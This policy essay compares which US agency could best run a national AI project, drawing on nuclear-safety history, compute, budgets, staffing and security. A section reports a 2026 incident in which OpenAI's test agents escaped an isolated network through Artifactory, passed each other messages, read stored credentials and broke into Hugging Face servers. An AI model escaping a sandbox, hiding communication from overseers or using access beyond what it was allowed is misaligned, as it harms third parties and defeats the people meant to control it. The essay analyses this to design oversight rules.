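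Sandia engineers had helped Walske with the limits, and the laboratories then had to meet them. Wolfgang explains that nobody could test enough parts to prove a failure rate of one in a million. The laboratories therefore put two independent safety systems in series, each with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, so that both would fail at most once in a million accidents. Barriers keep stray electricity away from the parts that fire the weapon, and the signal that opens the barriers is unlike anything in nature or in a commercial power supply. Other essential parts fail early in a fire, so the bomb is inoperable before the barriers give way.

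This method would be hard for an AI project to copy because a capable model, unlike a fire, might look for a way around the second barrier.

The 1968 limits applied to new and refurbished weapons, so many older ones stayed in service. From 1974, Bob Peurifoy, a director at Sandia, pressed for the government to upgrade or retire them. Some of Sandia's own managers opposed him, partly because a recall would imply that the laboratory had made mistakes. The laboratory also couldn't make the armed forces change weapons they already held. Substandard weapons remained on the highest alert until 1990. That December, a panel under Drell published the House Armed Services Committee's review, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990).

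Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, suggests that the civilians persisted partly because Sandia's engineers expected to spend their whole careers on the weapons and felt responsible for them, while officers and Pentagon appointees often moved on quickly. Stevens worked at Sandia, so he may be generous to his colleagues, but Peurifoy's 16-year campaign supports his explanation.

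A civilian AI project that gave copies of a model to the armed forces could end up in Sandia's position, aware of a flaw but unable to fix it. Before handing over the copies, it would need to secure the right to withdraw or replace them.

### Naval Reactors and the Atomic Energy Commission

Naval Reactors, which the navy and the civilian Energy Department run jointly, has one of the best safety records in the American nuclear programme. It is responsible for the reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it from the late 1940s until 1982, holding posts in both the navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. The director now serves an eight-year term and oversees the reactors from design to disposal, including crew training. The navy says its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

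Naval Reactors largely regulates itself, and its success counts against the view that builders should never check their own work. Its circumstances help explain that success. Sailors live close to the reactor, so the organisation's own people would be the first to suffer from a mistake. The director stays long enough to answer for past decisions. The designs change slowly, so engineers can learn from years of experience with similar machines. Congress could give the head of an AI project a long term too, but frontier models change every few months and their failures could harm people far away.

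Joint control alone did not ensure safety. The army also ran a reactor programme with the Atomic Energy Commission. Three weeks before the Goldsboro crash, the programme's SL-1 reactor in Idaho exploded, killing all three operators. In that design, pulling a single control rod out too far could start a runaway reaction.

The commission had a clearer conflict of interest in civilian nuclear power, because from 1954 it both promoted the industry and licensed its plants. In 1965 its researchers found that a severe reactor accident could be much worse than an earlier study had estimated, but the commission did not release the findings until 1973. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from its own laboratories questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work as well as the commission claimed. Congress broke up the commission with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear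 Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, while the weapons and laboratories went to a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

The reform left the weapons plants without an outside regulator, and they had already done great damage. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) says the government shielded them from independent oversight to maximise production, which seriously harmed workers, neighbours and the environment. Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, is still the most contaminated nuclear waste site in the Western Hemisphere. In December 1949 its staff deliberately released radioactive iodine to help the air force learn to detect Soviet plants. People living nearby did not find out until 1986.

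Doctors also injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947, first under the army's Manhattan Project and then under the commission. Few if any of the patients knew what they were getting. In April 1947 a commission official told staff not to release papers on human experiments that might cause lawsuits or bad publicity. The security agencies behaved no better. The Pentagon paid for research in Cincinnati in which doctors exposed cancer patients to whole-body radiation. The CIA gave people LSD without their knowledge, then destroyed most of the records in 1973.

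A civilian department does not reliably prevent dangerous work or secret experiments. All these programmes combined secrecy with a belief that the work was urgent, and a national AI project would probably have both.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

In 1988 Congress created an outside watchdog for the weapons plants, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the board has five seats and about 110 staff, and oversees roughly 100 facilities. It has resident inspectors at five sites and publishes their weekly reports. It can also hold hearings and, according to DNFSB's *Board Tools*, issue subpoenas.

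The board's main power is to send the energy secretary a formal recommendation. The board must publish it and the secretary must answer in writing, but the secretary can refuse it. The board cannot write rules, fine anyone or shut a plant.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board finds problems that insiders miss. In January 2024 it told the Department of Energy that Los Alamos had not analysed accidents such as a vehicle carrying radioactive material going over a cliff. It also questioned the design of a plutonium plant at Savannah River, which assumed workers would notice a spill or fire and leave before receiving any radiation. For years the department usually took such advice seriously. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an undated profile, reports that the department had never formally rejected a recommendation.

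This system depended on the Department of Energy's goodwill. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) quotes the law's description of the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of defense nuclear facilities. The weapons plants therefore still have the conflict of interest that Congress removed from civilian nuclear power in 1974.

The board also depended on presidents to fill its seats. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when the retirement of its chair, Joyce Connery, left it with two members. In November, the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported that the Senate had still received no nominations. By then another member's term had ended, leaving only Patricia Lee, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. The staff have continued their inspections, but board officials told GAO that the board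 could not issue recommendations or hold hearings without a quorum.

The department has also restricted what the board can see, although the law requires "prompt and unfettered access". ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) reports that the department explicitly refused eight requests in the first half of 2026. Lee told Congress that the restrictions had prevented a review of electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant in Texas. Sandia's engineers had worked on this same danger for decades. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on 23 November that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada nuclear site.

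The Arms Control Association links the refusals to "Project Velocity", a department effort that it believes is meant to weaken safety rules and speed up weapons production. The association campaigns on these issues, so its view of the department's motives deserves some caution. In 2025, department officials told GAO that the state of the board did not affect their daily dealings with it.

Hastings-Woodhouse would model appointments to her proposed AGI board on those to the safety board. She wants the AGI board's decisions to be binding, and the events of 2025 and 2026 are a strong argument for that.

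### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, showed how hard it can be to spot an AI accident and respond in time. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models, including an experimental one it did not plan to release. The tests ran on a network that was supposed to be isolated, with some of the models' usual safeguards off.

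OpenAI's technical report explains that the AI agents escaped through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with approved software. They then searched Hugging Face for material that might help them complete the tests. They used login credentials left exposed online, ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, one of the outside reviewers, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

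| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a hacking test, but they let it continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw |
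| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated a new alert and found that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the experimental model |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside reviewers published their reports |

OpenAI therefore had warnings for almost two months before it connected its agents to the break-in. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face, the victim, to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), this was when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents had also read 956 stored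 secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

Public disclosure was quick once OpenAI knew about the attack, but it lacked detail at first. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a detailed report while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points, according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, conducted the outside review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the 27 June decision to let the test continue, which may have been the best chance to prevent the attack.

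### If a government had run the tests

The following analysis compares what would have happened if the same people had run the same tests for a national AI project under each type of agency's current rules.

In a defence programme, OpenAI would probably have been a contractor. Defence contractors generally have to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours. Staff who thought the alert of 27 June was ordinary test behaviour might not have reported it. The discovery of 5 July would almost certainly have counted as an incident, though, so the Pentagon should have known by 8 July, three days before the break-in began. The Pentagon's contracting officer could then have ordered OpenAI to stop work. But OpenAI would have said that it had fixed the flaw, and officials who wanted a powerful hacking tool might have been glad to believe it.

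The Pentagon might also have kept the tests on a network with no physical connection to the internet. This would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents could still have attacked other computers on the classified network. If the agents had escaped, the Pentagon could have kept its responsibility secret.

An intelligence agency such as the NSA would have had more people able to recognise what the agents were doing. Its director could have halted the tests with one order. The law would have required it to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a significant failure, but few other people would have heard. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, but might never have learned who was responsible. OpenAI reported the first Artifactory flaw to the program's maker on 6 July, a day after finding the damage. The NSA might have wanted to keep such a flaw for its own use, as it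 did with the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry attack.

In a civilian programme, the Energy Department would have had to report a confirmed incident to the cyber agency CISA, usually within an hour. Because CISA also receives reports from private companies, it might have connected the two incidents after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, before OpenAI did. The energy secretary or the laboratory's director could have stopped the tests, and CAISI could have given a second opinion. The Energy Department's safety rules also let contractors' employees stop work they reasonably believe is dangerous, though officials wrote them for physical hazards. But at a weapons laboratory, the tests might have run on a national security system outside CISA's authority, and the public might have learned as little as it would from the Pentagon.

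None of these agencies could be relied on to notice an intrusion quickly. In 2020 Russian hackers used software from a company called SolarWinds to get into the networks of several departments, including Energy and Homeland Security, and stayed there for months. A private security firm, FireEye, discovered the operation.

The choice of agency would have affected who heard about the break-in more than whether it happened. On 27 June the people on duty could already have stopped the test but thought that was unnecessary. They also knew that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

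A fixed rule would have helped more than another official with the power to halt the test. The rule could be that any unexplained attempt to get around a network barrier stops the test, and that someone outside the team must approve the restart. An outside reviewer might still have approved the restart of 7 July, because OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about. But a careful reviewer would have asked why the agents were trying to get out and whether they would try again.

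### What the law could require

Some safeguards would be stronger in one agency than another, whatever laws Congress passed. An energy secretary has more reason than a defence secretary to care about civilian uses, so may feel slightly less pressure to rush a military system, although both answer to the same president. An intelligence agency has the strongest motive to keep a flaw secret. The Energy Department's laboratories can offer long technical careers, which helped Sandia's engineers to keep arguing for safer nuclear weapons. The Pentagon and the NSA have more experience of running isolated networks.

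Protection for dissenters also currently depends on the agency, but Congress could change that. The main whistleblower law for federal employees does not cover the CIA or the NSA, whose staff have narrower channels, mostly inspectors general and the intelligence committees. Contractors at most other agencies are legally protected when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but this protection excludes intelligence contractors.

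Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a researcher may be unable to prove that an AI danger meets this standard, because experts disagree so much about the risks. One proposal she cites would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She would also copy the NRC's procedure for technical disagreements, in which three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, review the complaint. The objector can stay anonymous by speaking through a representative, and can appeal the decision.

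Congress could give any national AI project the same basic safety rules:

- a maximum acceptable risk, in units as clear as those of the 1968 letter;
- reports at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list;
- an automatic halt after any unexplained attempt to escape a test, with outside approval for the restart;
- a deadline for telling a body outside the department about accidents, and for warning anyone they have harmed;
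- outside reviewers who decide for themselves which dates and records to examine.

The risk limit would be the hardest to apply, because nobody can yet calculate the chance of losing control of a model nearly as precisely as engineers can calculate the chance of a bomb's switches failing. The other measures need only good records and people willing to enforce them. Reporting should also begin well before a model becomes dangerous enough to halt. Hastings-Woodhouse would set the reporting threshold far below the halting threshold to give leaders time to prepare.

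Enforcement is the weak point, as the safety board's loss of access shows. Even a regulator with binding powers, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can come under pressure. Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that more than 400 people have left the NRC since President Trump took office. At a meeting in 2025, Seth Cohen, who later became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told officials, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." Cary's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* reports that the federal government is also taking over the selection of members for Hanford's citizens' advisory board, where local groups used to nominate their own.

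Officials would find these rules harder to ignore if the project's funding depended on following them. Congress could pay for large training runs a few months at a time and have its auditors at GAO report before each payment on whether inspectors had received full access. If they had not, Congress could withhold the payment.

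## Which could staff, equip and protect the project

Companies own most of the chips and employ most of the researchers, so the practical question is mainly which agency could obtain both and then keep the results safe.

### How large a project could be

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate the largest training run a US project could manage. They assume that the government pools the companies' chips and that spending reaches the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks. Under those assumptions, they think the project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took.

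Apollo's peak of 0.8 per cent of GDP would now be $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho assume three years of spending at that rate, with 80 per cent going on hardware. A dollar of hardware buys about 22 billion operations a second, and they expect that to improve by 30 per cent a year. The training run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and achieves 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed, which doubles because the chips can work at lower precision:

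0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

They also extrapolate Nvidia's sales to estimate that the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips. They put the resulting training run at about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, though the speed and precision assumed in the first calculation would give just under 2 × 10²⁹.

Running all those chips at one site would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think new gas plants could supply this if the government used the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first.

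So far, chip supply supports Berg and Ho's estimate better than power supply does. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the sites Epoch tracks around the world, most of them American, held the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s. But the largest site had about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, and the largest planned one will have less than 2.3 gigawatts when complete in 2028. Berg and Ho's run would need about 6.7 gigawatts, excluding cooling and other overheads.

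In December 2024, Energy Department officials told Harris and Harris that nobody could assemble more than 1 gigawatt in one place over the next couple of years. Harris and Harris thought 3 to 5 gigawatts was possible with large gas turbines and exemptions from environmental rules. The officials were nearly right, though nobody has tried the exemptions on that scale.

Spreading the training run over several sites would make electricity easier to find, but intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that the links between sites would be too vulnerable, even on dedicated cables. A project that kept to one site for this reason would have to accept a smaller run or a later date.

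Berg and Ho give other reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and developers need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one. They also find that pooling the companies' chips alone would give the project four to five times the computing power of the largest existing developer and bring progress forward by about a year. Public money would add less than it seems, because the big data centre companies were already expected to spend more than the Apollo level in 2025. The most valuable thing an agency could bring is therefore the authority to combine what the companies own.

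### Government and company computers

The Energy Department has the best-known government supercomputers, but they are small by AI companies' standards. The table combines November 2026 power figures from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) with those from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Energy Department machine | Megawatts | Company site | Megawatts |
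|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (Argonne) | 38.7 | New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 |
| El Capitan (Livermore) | 29.7 | Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 |
| Frontier (Oak Ridge) | 24.6 | Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 |
| Total | 93.0 | Total | 2,807 |

The largest company site has 27 times the power of the department's largest machine, and the top three together have 30 times as much. The comparison is rough because the government figures are the power the machines drew during a speed test, while the company figures are estimates of capacity. Epoch says about 80 per cent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which would put the first ratio between 19 and 38.

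Comparing power also understates the gap, because the department built these machines mainly for simulations that need high precision. Its newest, Lux, is better suited to AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), Lux has just over 4,000 AMD chips and a peak AI training speed equal to roughly 10,000 H100s. By ITPro's figures, the two largest company sites have the equivalent of 2.1 million. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that half of Lux's time goes to the Genesis Mission and half to AMD.

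The department is buying larger machines, but slowly. Solstice, the computer planned for Argonne, would have about as much AI computing power as the largest company site had in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record for AI computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The department ordered Discovery in 2025, and it is due in 2028. If the trend continues, the record will grow more than tenfold between the order and the delivery.

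The security agencies don't publish comparable figures. The NSA's data centre in Utah, which opened in 2014, reportedly has about 65 megawatts of power capacity, and no public evidence suggests that the Pentagon has a site with anything close to New Carlisle's capacity. An agency that wanted to start quickly would have to use the companies' data centres.

### Budgets and emergency powers

The Pentagon has far more money than any civilian department. Congress gave the Energy Department just over $49 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Energy Funding Bill* (2026). A Senate draft would raise this to $54.2 billion for 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*, which also reports that Senator Chris Coons expects the final defence total to be closer to $1 trillion. About half of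 the Energy Department's money already goes to weapons and naval reactors. The House version has $27.1 billion for the National Nuclear Security Administration and $8.5 billion for the Office of Science, according to its sponsor, Representative Chuck Fleischmann, in *Fleischmann Remarks at Rules Committee on H.R. 9022*.

An Apollo-sized AI project would cost about four and a half times the Energy Department's budget, or a quarter of the Pentagon's. Neither department could pay for it from existing funds, because Congress decides what each account is for and lets the Pentagon move only several billion dollars a year between accounts. The Pentagon's larger budget would help more with a pilot project or an emergency start than with the full programme.

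Harris and Harris want the project to have "no-year" money, which the agency can keep past the end of the fiscal year if it hasn't been spent. The Energy Department already gets most of its money this way, while the Pentagon's research funds normally expire after two years. This is a small advantage for Energy, since Congress could write the same terms into a defence budget.

Despite its name, the Defense Production Act gives emergency purchasing powers to civilian departments as well as the Pentagon. Under a 2012 executive order, the Commerce Department handles priority orders for most industrial goods, including chips, and the Energy Department handles those for energy supplies. Several departments can also make loans or promise to buy a factory's output. Berg and Ho note that the government invoked the act more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic, when much of the work was civilian.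 But most of the act is temporary, so a long project would depend on Congress renewing it.

The Pentagon controls the DX rating, which gives a project the highest priority with suppliers, but it can extend that rating to a civilian programme. President Kennedy gave Apollo a DX rating in 1962, and NASA still ran the programme.

The Pentagon also has more practice with "other transactions", contracts that avoid many of the usual purchasing rules. It used them for its 2025 agreements with AI companies. The Department of Energy has a similar power but has used it much less.

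### Records on large projects

The Energy Department has a poor record on large construction projects. Its Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee is nearly $4 billion over budget and eight years late, according to *$308 Million to Keep the Lights On in a Building From 1945* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post that appears to draw on GAO's audits. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) will have to spend $308 million to keep the old building running until 2035. The same blog's *The Design Standard NNSA Lowered to Keep Its Plutonium Factory on Schedule* (2026) reports that the NNSA tried to save time on a plutonium plant in South Carolina by waiving its rule that a design must be 90 per cent mature. The design still fell behind, and the plant's estimated cost more than doubled.

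The department also has few people to supervise its contractors. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, reports that the NNSA's federal staff had fallen from 1,991 to 1,755 in little more than a year, mainly because it hired few people while others retired or resigned. That leaves one federal employee for every 40 contractor employees. A month earlier, GAO reported that the agency was spending over $20 billion a year on its nine main operating contracts. If the Energy Department took on a frontier AI project, it would need new supervisors who understood AI, and it would have to compete with companies to hire them.

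The Pentagon has similar problems. By 2024, the estimated cost of its Sentinel nuclear missile had risen by 81 per cent, to about $141 billion. This exceeded the legal limit on cost growth by so much that the Pentagon had to justify the programme to Congress again. Defense Daily's *GAO: Nuclear Modernization Programs Show Mixed Progress* reports that, according to GAO, the programme still faces considerable uncertainty.

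Nuclear factories and missiles are much harder to build than data centres, so these examples are only moderately useful. Supercomputers are a closer comparison, and the Energy Department has done better with them. Frontier opened in 2022, roughly as planned, though Aurora, first due in 2018, was not complete until 2023 because of problems at Intel. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, and no department has come close to that speed. Whether the Pentagon or the Energy Department ran the project, it would do better to let companies manage the construction.

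### Theft, sabotage and supply chains

Security agencies have a stronger claim to expertise in protection. In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a roughly $2 billion AI data centre with former special forces and intelligence officers. One of the officers thought an attacker could destroy a key component for under $20,000, and the site's security chief guessed that repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris say a few hundred thousand dollars of extra protection would fix the weakness.

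Outsiders can't check this claim because the published report blacks out the weapon, the component and the type of data centre. The redactions may well be prudent, but they make it hard to tell a demonstrated weakness from one officer's opinion.

Servers contain small chips called baseboard management controllers, which monitor temperature and power and keep working when the main machine is off. An attacker who took over these chips would have deep access to the server, and a single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of them. Many electrical substations also contain Chinese parts. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from mining to installation. Gaining that control would take years, so a project that began soon would inherit many of these weaknesses whichever department ran it.

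A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that left the company's model weights open to theft. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said managers knew about both but left them unfixed for months. Securing the data centre also wouldn't stop experts from passing on methods in conversation. Researchers told Harris and Harris that two experts could convey a method that makes training ten times more efficient in ten minutes.

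Harris and Harris advise the NSA to work directly with every frontier developer and test each one's defences, alongside private security firms. They also want the government to warn developers regularly about foreign threats and declassify useful information quickly. One former military security specialist said he would not trust an AI chip to withstand a foreign state unless the NSA or the CIA had helped to design it. This is good evidence that the project would need the NSA's help, but not that the NSA would need to command it.

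The NSA has also failed to protect its own secrets. Edward Snowden leaked its documents, it lost control of its hacking tools, and a contractor, Harold Martin, took secret material home for about 20 years before his arrest in 2016. Investigators seized roughly 50 terabytes from him. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes, so he could have taken several frontier models.

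The armed forces and the CIA have had similar failures. In 2010 an army analyst, Chelsea Manning, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents. In 2017 WikiLeaks published the CIA's hacking tools, and the agency called its security practices "woefully lax" in its own review. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Air National Guard, posted secret documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. His superiors had already caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need.

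All of these leakers had security clearances, so vetting is not enough. Rudman's panel found much the same at the nuclear laboratories. These cases don't show that the security agencies are worse than companies, because companies may not notice a theft and agencies rarely publicise the thefts they prevent. Limiting how much data can leave a computer and requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights would protect the project better than moving it to another department.

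### Clearances and foreign-born researchers

Harris and Harris quote a senior researcher at a leading AI company who said that "well over 50%" of its researchers were born abroad, and that many were Chinese citizens. This is one person's estimate, but it is consistent with broader data. The research group MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that, among the top researchers working in the United States, about as many had taken their first degree in China as in America.

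A 1995 executive order generally limits security clearances to US citizens, in both civilian and military departments. Foreign-born researchers who have become citizens can apply, though having relatives in China may delay their application or lead to its denial. Non-citizens can sometimes get a "limited access authorization", normally only up to the secret level. Harris and Harris want to expand this programme greatly. They also want private firms to do the background checks, because the government's process for top-secret clearances is slow and can miss even a criminal record in another county.

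Some argue that strict vetting is necessary because Chinese intelligence puts pressure on researchers through their families in China. But excluding researchers can also weaken security. In 1950 the United States withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He went back to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

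The Energy Department has a modest advantage here. Its science laboratories already employ many foreign scientists on unclassified work, and these scientists could do some basic and safety research there while cleared staff handled the model weights. The Pentagon could get much the same result by paying universities for such research.

### Pay and relocation

Federal pay rules would put off many researchers. The main civil service scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, while a few AI researchers received offers worth more than $100 million in 2025. The scale does not apply to contractors' employees. The government normally reimburses contractors for no more than about $670,000 per employee, but agencies can make exceptions for scientists, and a company can add its own money or shares. An Energy or Pentagon project could therefore pay almost as well as the companies do now if it left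 researchers on company payrolls, but not if it made them civil servants.

Location could matter as much as money. Harris and Harris recommend putting both the research and the computers at new sites far from cities, where spies would find it harder to listen in. They admit that some researchers would refuse to leave San Francisco and live under close surveillance, but they suspect that many of the best would come anyway because these people see their work as a calling. This guess is based on conversations with people who had not yet had to choose whether to move.

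The Energy Department could offer a compromise. Its Livermore weapons laboratory is about 45 miles from San Francisco and already has guards, computers for classified work and staff with security clearances. The site would be less isolated than Harris and Harris recommend, but the project might lose fewer people than it would at a remote one.

### Would researchers refuse military work?

The best-known refusal was over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in it, and around a dozen resigned. Google let its contract expire the next year and promised not to build AI for weapons. The signatories were only about 5 per cent of the parent company's workforce, but their protest changed Google's policy for several years. Other companies took over the work, however, and Maven continued.

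Employers have since become less accommodating. Google fired about 50 people in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and dropped its promise about weapons in 2025. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows that a company's leaders can still object to some military uses. Resignations would hurt a national project more than they hurt Google. If the core team had only a few hundred members, as Aschenbrenner expects, losing a dozen could delay the project.

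Surveys suggest that most AI specialists don't reject all military work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed about 160 professionals at American companies, and most were positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects. They were more willing to do the work when its purpose was humanitarian. In another survey, 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to military logistics. They also had little trust in national militaries to develop AI in the public interest.

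Both surveys date from 2019, before today's AI companies hired most of their staff, and neither included a question about whether people would do the same work for the Energy Department. The answers suggest researchers care more about what the system is for than about who pays. A civilian department would probably recruit some people whom the Pentagon couldn't, but it might lose them if the armed forces set the project's goals. The people most likely to leave may also be those most willing to object to a dangerous test, so losing them could make the project less safe as well as slower.

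### What one agency could lend another

Federal agencies often work for each other. The Economy Act of 1932 lets one agency pay another for goods and services, and the Energy Department's laboratories do a great deal of work for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

| Advantage | Who has it | Could another agency use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large budget | Pentagon | Yes, if Congress agrees |
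| DX priority for suppliers | Pentagon | Yes, as Apollo did |
| Secure sites | Energy, Pentagon | Yes |
| Armed defence | Armed forces | Yes, but under military commanders |
| Knowledge of foreign hackers | NSA, CIA | The advice, but rarely the sources |
| Supercomputer specialists | Energy | Yes, for a time |
| Researchers' trust in a civilian employer | Energy, Commerce, science agencies | No |

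Trust is the hardest of these assets for one agency to lend another, because a researcher who refuses to work for the Pentagon will not be reassured if it hires a few Energy Department managers. The security agencies can share their main strengths more easily, which favours a civilian department, provided that their help is dependable. The NSA could recall its specialists in a crisis, just when the project most needed them, so Congress should set by law how many it lends and for how long.

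## How rivals and allies would respond

A national AI project could alarm other governments even if Washington wanted it only for protection. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. When one state tries to make itself safer, others can't be sure of its purpose, so they arm themselves too, and everyone may end up less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and when attackers have the advantage.

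Both conditions could apply to AI. A model that finds software flaws can help a government repair its own systems or break into someone else's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. They also warn that if AI could improve very quickly, a government might fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. In a crisis, they add, even a mistaken fear of attack could make that government quick to strike.

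Rendall and his colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American project could prompt it to start. The Manhattan Project is a precedent for racing a rival that isn't racing. Fear of a German bomb drove its early work, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building one during the war. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several of the project's scientists later blamed its lack of caution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. She adds that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past.

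### Would a civilian project look less threatening?

A defence ministry's job is to prepare for war, so Chinese planners would have reason to assume it wanted AI for that purpose. The People's Liberation Army could also cite a Pentagon project to argue for a bigger AI budget. And the project's leaders might in fact be more competitive than civilian leaders would be. Aguirre writes that when certain military and national security leaders discuss such a technology in private, they ask how to get it first, not how to avoid its risks. The claim is plausible, but he offers no evidence from these discussions.

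Barnett and Scher list civilian advisers, bureaucracy, public input and cautious leaders as things that might make a US project less inclined to race. They don't estimate how much any of these would help, and a project run by the Pentagon could have all of them.

The opposing view is that rivals judge a project by what it can do, regardless of who runs it. Chinese officials know that the US Energy Department designs nuclear warheads. Their own law requires companies to help the intelligence services, so they may find it hard to believe that an American civilian department would keep a powerful model from the Pentagon. Leaders can also make a civilian project seem military by how they describe it. Barnett and Scher warn that other countries could see a US project as a new Manhattan Project, or that the government might even describe it that way. President Trump has already compared the Energy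 Department's Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project.

China's public complaints give this view some support. At the first US-Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Beijing objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, according to a Chinese radio report in 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. The Commerce Department had imposed most of those restrictions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the department tightened its chip rules again in November 2026 and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Premier Li Qiang had warned in 2025 that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, a concern that would apply to a civilian monopoly as well as a military one.

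No senior Chinese official seems to have said publicly which American department Beijing would prefer to see in charge. Official statements are also a weak guide to what the army tells Xi Jinping in private, and Pentagon control of the project might affect that advice more than it affects public statements.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a bid for exclusive control of superintelligence would invite rivals to sabotage it. An American project close to success would threaten China whether the Americans lost control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or kept control, which would leave China at their mercy. The Chinese government would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the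 resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

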